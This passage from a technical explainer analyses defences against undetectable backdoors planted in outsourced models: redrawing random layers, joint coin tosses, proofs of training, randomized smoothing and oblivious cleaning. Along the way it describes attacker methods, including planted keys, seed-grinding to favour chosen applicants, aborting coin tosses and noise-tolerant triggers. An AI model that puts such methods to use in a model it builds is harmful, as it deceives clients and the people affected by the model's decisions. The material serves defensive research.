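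If only a readout follows the random layer, retraining takes little compute. Fitting the readout by least squares takes about Nm² multiplications for N examples and m features. For the models of Collins and colleagues, with 6,000 examples and 1,200 features, that is about 9 billion multiplications, which take less than a second on a laptop. A million examples and 10,000 features would take about a quarter of an hour at 100 billion multiplications per second.

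Replacing the random layer changes individual decisions. Collins and colleagues note that two clean models with independently drawn layers make unrelated decisions on individual inputs, despite having the same overall accuracy. If two models are each right 68% of the time and make their errors independently, they disagree on about 43% of inputs. The bank would have to explain to some customers why a new set of random numbers turned an approval into a refusal.

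In a deep network, the later layers have adapted to one projection. A new matrix mixes the inputs differently, so all of those layers must be retrained, at nearly the original cost. The bank hired Snoogle because it couldn't afford to do that training itself. The bank could give Snoogle an honestly generated matrix and ask for a second training run, but Snoogle could then hide a signature check in the trained layers instead.

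The work needed to replace random values varies just as much among the systems described at the start. The random rotation in TurboQuant needs no training, so an operator can draw a new one whenever the cache is empty. Redrawing the random matrices in a VeRA adapter means retraining only its short vectors. Replacing a BEST-RQ codebook means repeating the pretraining, and replacing a network's initial weights means training it again from scratch. Nobody can redraw weights that training has changed, because they have no known distribution.

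Where retraining costs too much, the bank could mix in a little fresh randomness and keep the later layers. The papers on these backdoors don't test this, and the numbers below are rough calculations. The bank would replace each Gaussian weight w with √(1−ρ²)·w + ρe, where e is a new standard Gaussian number. A layer without a backdoor would keep exactly the same distribution. By the earlier estimates for random changes in training, ρ = 0.01 would remove almost all of the projection key's advantage, and ρ = 0.02 would do the same to a cosine key of length 20. Ordinary inputs are affected much less. Their projections change by only 1%, and the features of an input of length 1 keep 99% of their signal.

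This fails when ordinary inputs are about as long as the key, because the noise then damages both equally. To weaken a cosine key of length 2 as much, ρ would have to be 0.2, which would leave the features of an input of length 1 with only 45% of their signal.

### Where the random values come from

It would be better to start with random values that nobody could have planted. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

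The simplest approach is for the bank to supply the random values itself. It could send all the weights, which take up about 600 kilobytes for the 76,800 in the layer of Collins and colleagues, or just a 16-byte seed for generating them. This protects the bank but not its customers or its regulator, since the bank could now plant a key itself.

Parties that don't trust each other can generate the random bits together. For example, the bank and Snoogle each choose a random string of bits. Each sends the other a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing its string, and they open the commitments only after both have arrived. The result has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If either party chose its string at random, the result is random whatever the other did. Without the commitments, whoever went second could choose a string that gave any result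 it wanted. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using a group of servers, at least one of which must be honest.

This protocol has a known weakness. The party that opens its envelope last learns the result first and can refuse to finish. If the others then start again, that party gets another try.

Snoogle could also draw the values itself and prove that it did so correctly. If it uses a public generator and discloses the seed, anyone can rebuild the layer and check that it matches. But this doesn't rule out that Snoogle picked a convenient seed.

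### What a proof of training leaves open

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a model came from running a stated algorithm on stated data. It can be zero-knowledge, which means the bank learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

Such a proof isn't enough if nobody checks the random values. For a cosine model, it shows that the agreed training program produces the delivered readout from *some* list of random values. A Gaussian draw could produce any list of numbers, including one with a planted key, so Snoogle could plant a key and still give a truthful proof. In the loan example, the proof would show that training on a feature with weights 0.8 and −0.3 led to a readout weight of 2, but not where the 0.8 and −0.3 came from.

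The proof therefore also has to show that an agreed generator produced the random values from an agreed seed. The bank can check this for a frozen layer without cryptography, because it can see the layer and rebuild it from the seed. Initial weights are harder to check because training has overwritten them, so only a proof of the whole training run can connect them to the finished model.

Proving a whole training run still takes a lot of computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that most early proofs covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. For neural networks, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image network.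 At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. The researchers consider step-by-step proofs impractical for large language models with current techniques.

One difficulty is that these proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while neural networks calculate with rounded decimals. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is about interactive proofs for calculations with rounded numbers.

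Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving less. The trainer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the trainer can't tune them to the test. For the operations the prototype covers, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in under half a second.

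But this proof covers only the finished model's score, so it doesn't check the initial random values. Snoogle could give a valid proof that a backdoored model scores well, because an undetectable backdoor doesn't change scores on ordinary tests.

Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit, which is that proofs of training suit a client who knows exactly which program to run and lacks only the computers. The bank also lacks the expertise to design a training procedure, and if it relies on Snoogle to design one, it can't check that Snoogle followed it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* adds that these proofs reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

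### How lucky would a seed have to be?

If the contract names a standard generator and Snoogle discloses the seed, Snoogle would need to find a seed that happens to produce a layer with the right pattern to plant a cosine key. The following calculation uses one number from Collins and colleagues but is not theirs.

With the looser settings, a row fits the key if ⟨g,s⟩ is within about 0.1 of a half-integer, and an honest row does so with probability 0.2. The probability that all 1,200 rows in a layer fit is 0.2¹²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸³⁹. A 128-bit seed has only about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying seeds is hopeless. Even the best layer found in 2⁶⁴ attempts, roughly 2 × 10¹⁹, would have only about 370 rows that fit the key, compared with 240 for a typical seed.

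Snoogle could also fix the seed first and look for a key afterwards. That doesn't help. A bound covering every 128-bit seed and every key of length up to 10 at once still puts the chance of a match below 10⁻³⁰⁰. (It represents all these keys by about 10²³⁰ of them, and widens the permitted miss from 0.1 to 0.16 to allow for the keys in between.)

The calculation assumes that Snoogle used the generator named in the contract. Snoogle could disclose a harmless seed along with a tampered generator that turns it into a planted layer, so the bank has to rebuild the layer with its own software. The bank has to protect that software too. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a poisoned build system, the software that turns source code into a running program, can silently put a backdoor back. One of its remedies is reproducible builds, which let independent parties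 compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs. The contract should also fix the generator's version and number format, or a harmless mismatch between two devices will look the same as a planted layer.

Some patterns also need far fewer coincidences. With 2⁶⁴ attempts, Snoogle could find a seed that makes 27 rows all fit a chosen key, so a layer with only 27 features isn't safe.

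Favouring particular people takes even less luck. Suppose ten of Snoogle's friends are borderline applicants, and honest models approve each of them half the time, independently. About one seed in 1,024 gives a model that approves all ten. If the readout trains in a second, Snoogle can expect to find such a seed in about 17 minutes. The layer would be a genuine output of the generator and would pass every test on the weights. Disclosing the seed doesn't prevent this, but a joint coin toss does if Snoogle has to commit to the data and the training program beforehand. However, a party can refuse to finish the toss, and Snoogle could do this repeatedly to get the thousand or so extra tries it needs.

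### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that leaves the model as it is and changes how the bank uses it. It is a version of the randomised smoothing described earlier. The model h gives numbers between −1 and 1, and the bank averages them over the noisy copies instead of taking the most common answer. If the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

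|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y. This holds however maliciously someone built h. If x and y are close together compared with σ, their clouds of noisy copies largely overlap, so the two averages are over nearly the same points.

The accuracy guarantee assumes that the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Smoothing then raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√d. The √d appears because noise of size σ in each of an input's d entries moves the input by about σ√d. A bank that doubts these assumptions can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on past applications. By the paper's formula, about 1,000 copies are enough to estimate each average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 100,000 are enough for 0.01.

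Adding more noise limits the key's effect but raises the bound on the added error. To ensure that a key of length r changes the output by at most ¼, σ must be about 15r. For a key of length 20 with 10,000 entries, σ is about 308, and the noise moves each input by about 30,000 units. The bound on the added error then stays below 0.1 only if the true answer changes by less than 0.00004 over the length of the key. The constant e√2, about 3.8, could be as low as 0.8, but a factor of five makes little difference here.

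If the key moves inputs further than the noise does, the guarantee no longer helps. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows σ can prepare by choosing a longer key. The attacker can also use an error-correcting code to make the signature backdoor tolerate noise.

Collins and colleagues did not test smoothing on the cosine backdoor, but it shouldn't work, because the key reverses the model's answer at almost every point, including the noisy copies. For any noise t, the output at x + s + t is the opposite of the output at x + t, apart from small errors. The average at x + s is therefore the opposite of the average at x, however much noise the bank adds. More noise can satisfy the inequality only by pushing both averages towards zero. By the kernel formula, this happens once the noise moves inputs by about half a unit, which makes the model useless for everybody.

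This is consistent with the theorem. A model that is accurate on a smooth task can't give opposite answers at x and x + s for most x if both points lie in the region where the data are. Adding the key must therefore usually move the input out of that region, where the theorem sets the smoothed output to zero. For the cosine key, then, the check for unusual inputs protects the bank, and the averaging adds nothing.

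Smoothing doesn't help against collisions either. With the planted projection, Az is close to zero, so A(x + z + t) is almost the same as A(x + t) for every noise vector t. The outputs for x and x + z therefore remain nearly the same after averaging over the noise. Smoothing's guarantee is that the outputs of nearby inputs become more alike, but removing a collision requires making the outputs of two distant inputs less alike. Mixing fresh randomness into the matrix does this, as calculated above.

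### Asking about other inputs instead

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to distrust smoothing. Smoothing queries the model only near the customer's input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. The paper's method instead queries the model at random points elsewhere and works out the answer from those.

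The idea comes from 1980s research on correcting faulty programs without needing to know which inputs they get wrong. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, a user picks a random number, say 38, and uses the program to compute 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67 modulo 100. The user then uses it to add 45 and 67, which gives 12. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so after many repetitions with new random numbers, the correct result wins a majority vote.

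Their definition of security requires the cleaned model to be essentially the same as one from an ideal distribution, which depends only on the true data and not on what Snoogle delivered. The definition doesn't mention backdoors. Under it, Snoogle's choices can't matter as long as its model is accurate enough, which the bank can test on a sample. The bank also has to assume that the true answers follow a known type of rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that every method needs some assumption about the data. Cleaning must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could just train one.

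For a linear rule in n dimensions, the bank computes the answer for an input x* by drawing a random point x, and then a second point x′ on the line through x* and x. It chooses x′ so that, taken alone, this point is also evenly distributed over the region of possible inputs. It queries the model at x and x′ and extends the straight line through the two answers back to x*. The bank repeats this and takes the median of the results. An attacker may have corrupted everything near x*, but each query looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually right.

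In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its boundary, so x and x′ tend to be close together and far from x*. Small errors at the two points therefore grow by a factor of about n at x*. With 100 inputs, the theorem gives an answer correct to within £1,000 only if the model is usually correct to within 50p. A refined version of the theorem reduces this growth slightly if the errors in the true data are harmless random noise.

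The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, and the bank needs no new data. However, fitting a linear rule with 100 inputs from scratch takes only somewhat more than 100 examples, so few banks would outsource it. The saving is larger for polynomials of degree k, because learning one takes on the order of nᵏ examples, while cleaning one takes only about k times as many queries as cleaning a linear rule. But the errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and k = 2.

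Another method handles yes-or-no inputs and cleans the whole model at once. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an even or odd number of certain entries are "yes". The method assumes that the true rule is close to one in which every weight is either zero or at least τ. An accurate model must then give noticeable weight to every parity with nonzero weight in that rule, even if the supplier built the model maliciously. The bank queries the supplier's model only to find these parities, and estimates their weights from its own data.

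With n = 1,024 input variables, this covers decision trees up to ten questions deep. The standard way to learn such rules from examples takes time that grows like n^(log n), or about 10³⁰ here, while the cleaning time grows only as a fixed power of n. But cleaning requires that all inputs be equally likely and that the delivered model be wrong on at most about one input in a million, ignoring constants.

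These theorems would cover any backdoor, including both planted keys. They would also remove collisions, because x and x + z would get the different answers that the true rule gives them. But real loan applications don't fit the theorems because they aren't evenly distributed. Income rises with age, and requested amounts rise with income. The clothing network of Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't fit either, because its embeddings have no true values to recover. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

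Later work has not closed this gap. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that automatically discovers random rewritings of this kind for functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped function used inside many networks. These rewritings could correct faulty components, but none is known for a loan decision. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) calls removal without detection the natural response when a defender can't obtain examples of the trigger.

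Practical removal methods for poisoned models have no such guarantees, and their success is hard to measure. *TARE* (2026) finds that whether a named defence removes a backdoor depends on the experimental setting, not the method. Its early results overstated how well removal worked because the defender's clean data weren't independent of the attacker's poisoned sample. One estimate of the effect later fell from 1.05 points to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. *TARE* recommends comparing each defended model with an unpoisoned twin. If the model has a frozen random layer and a simple readout, the bank can make such a twin by redrawing the layer and retraining, and then use the twin instead.
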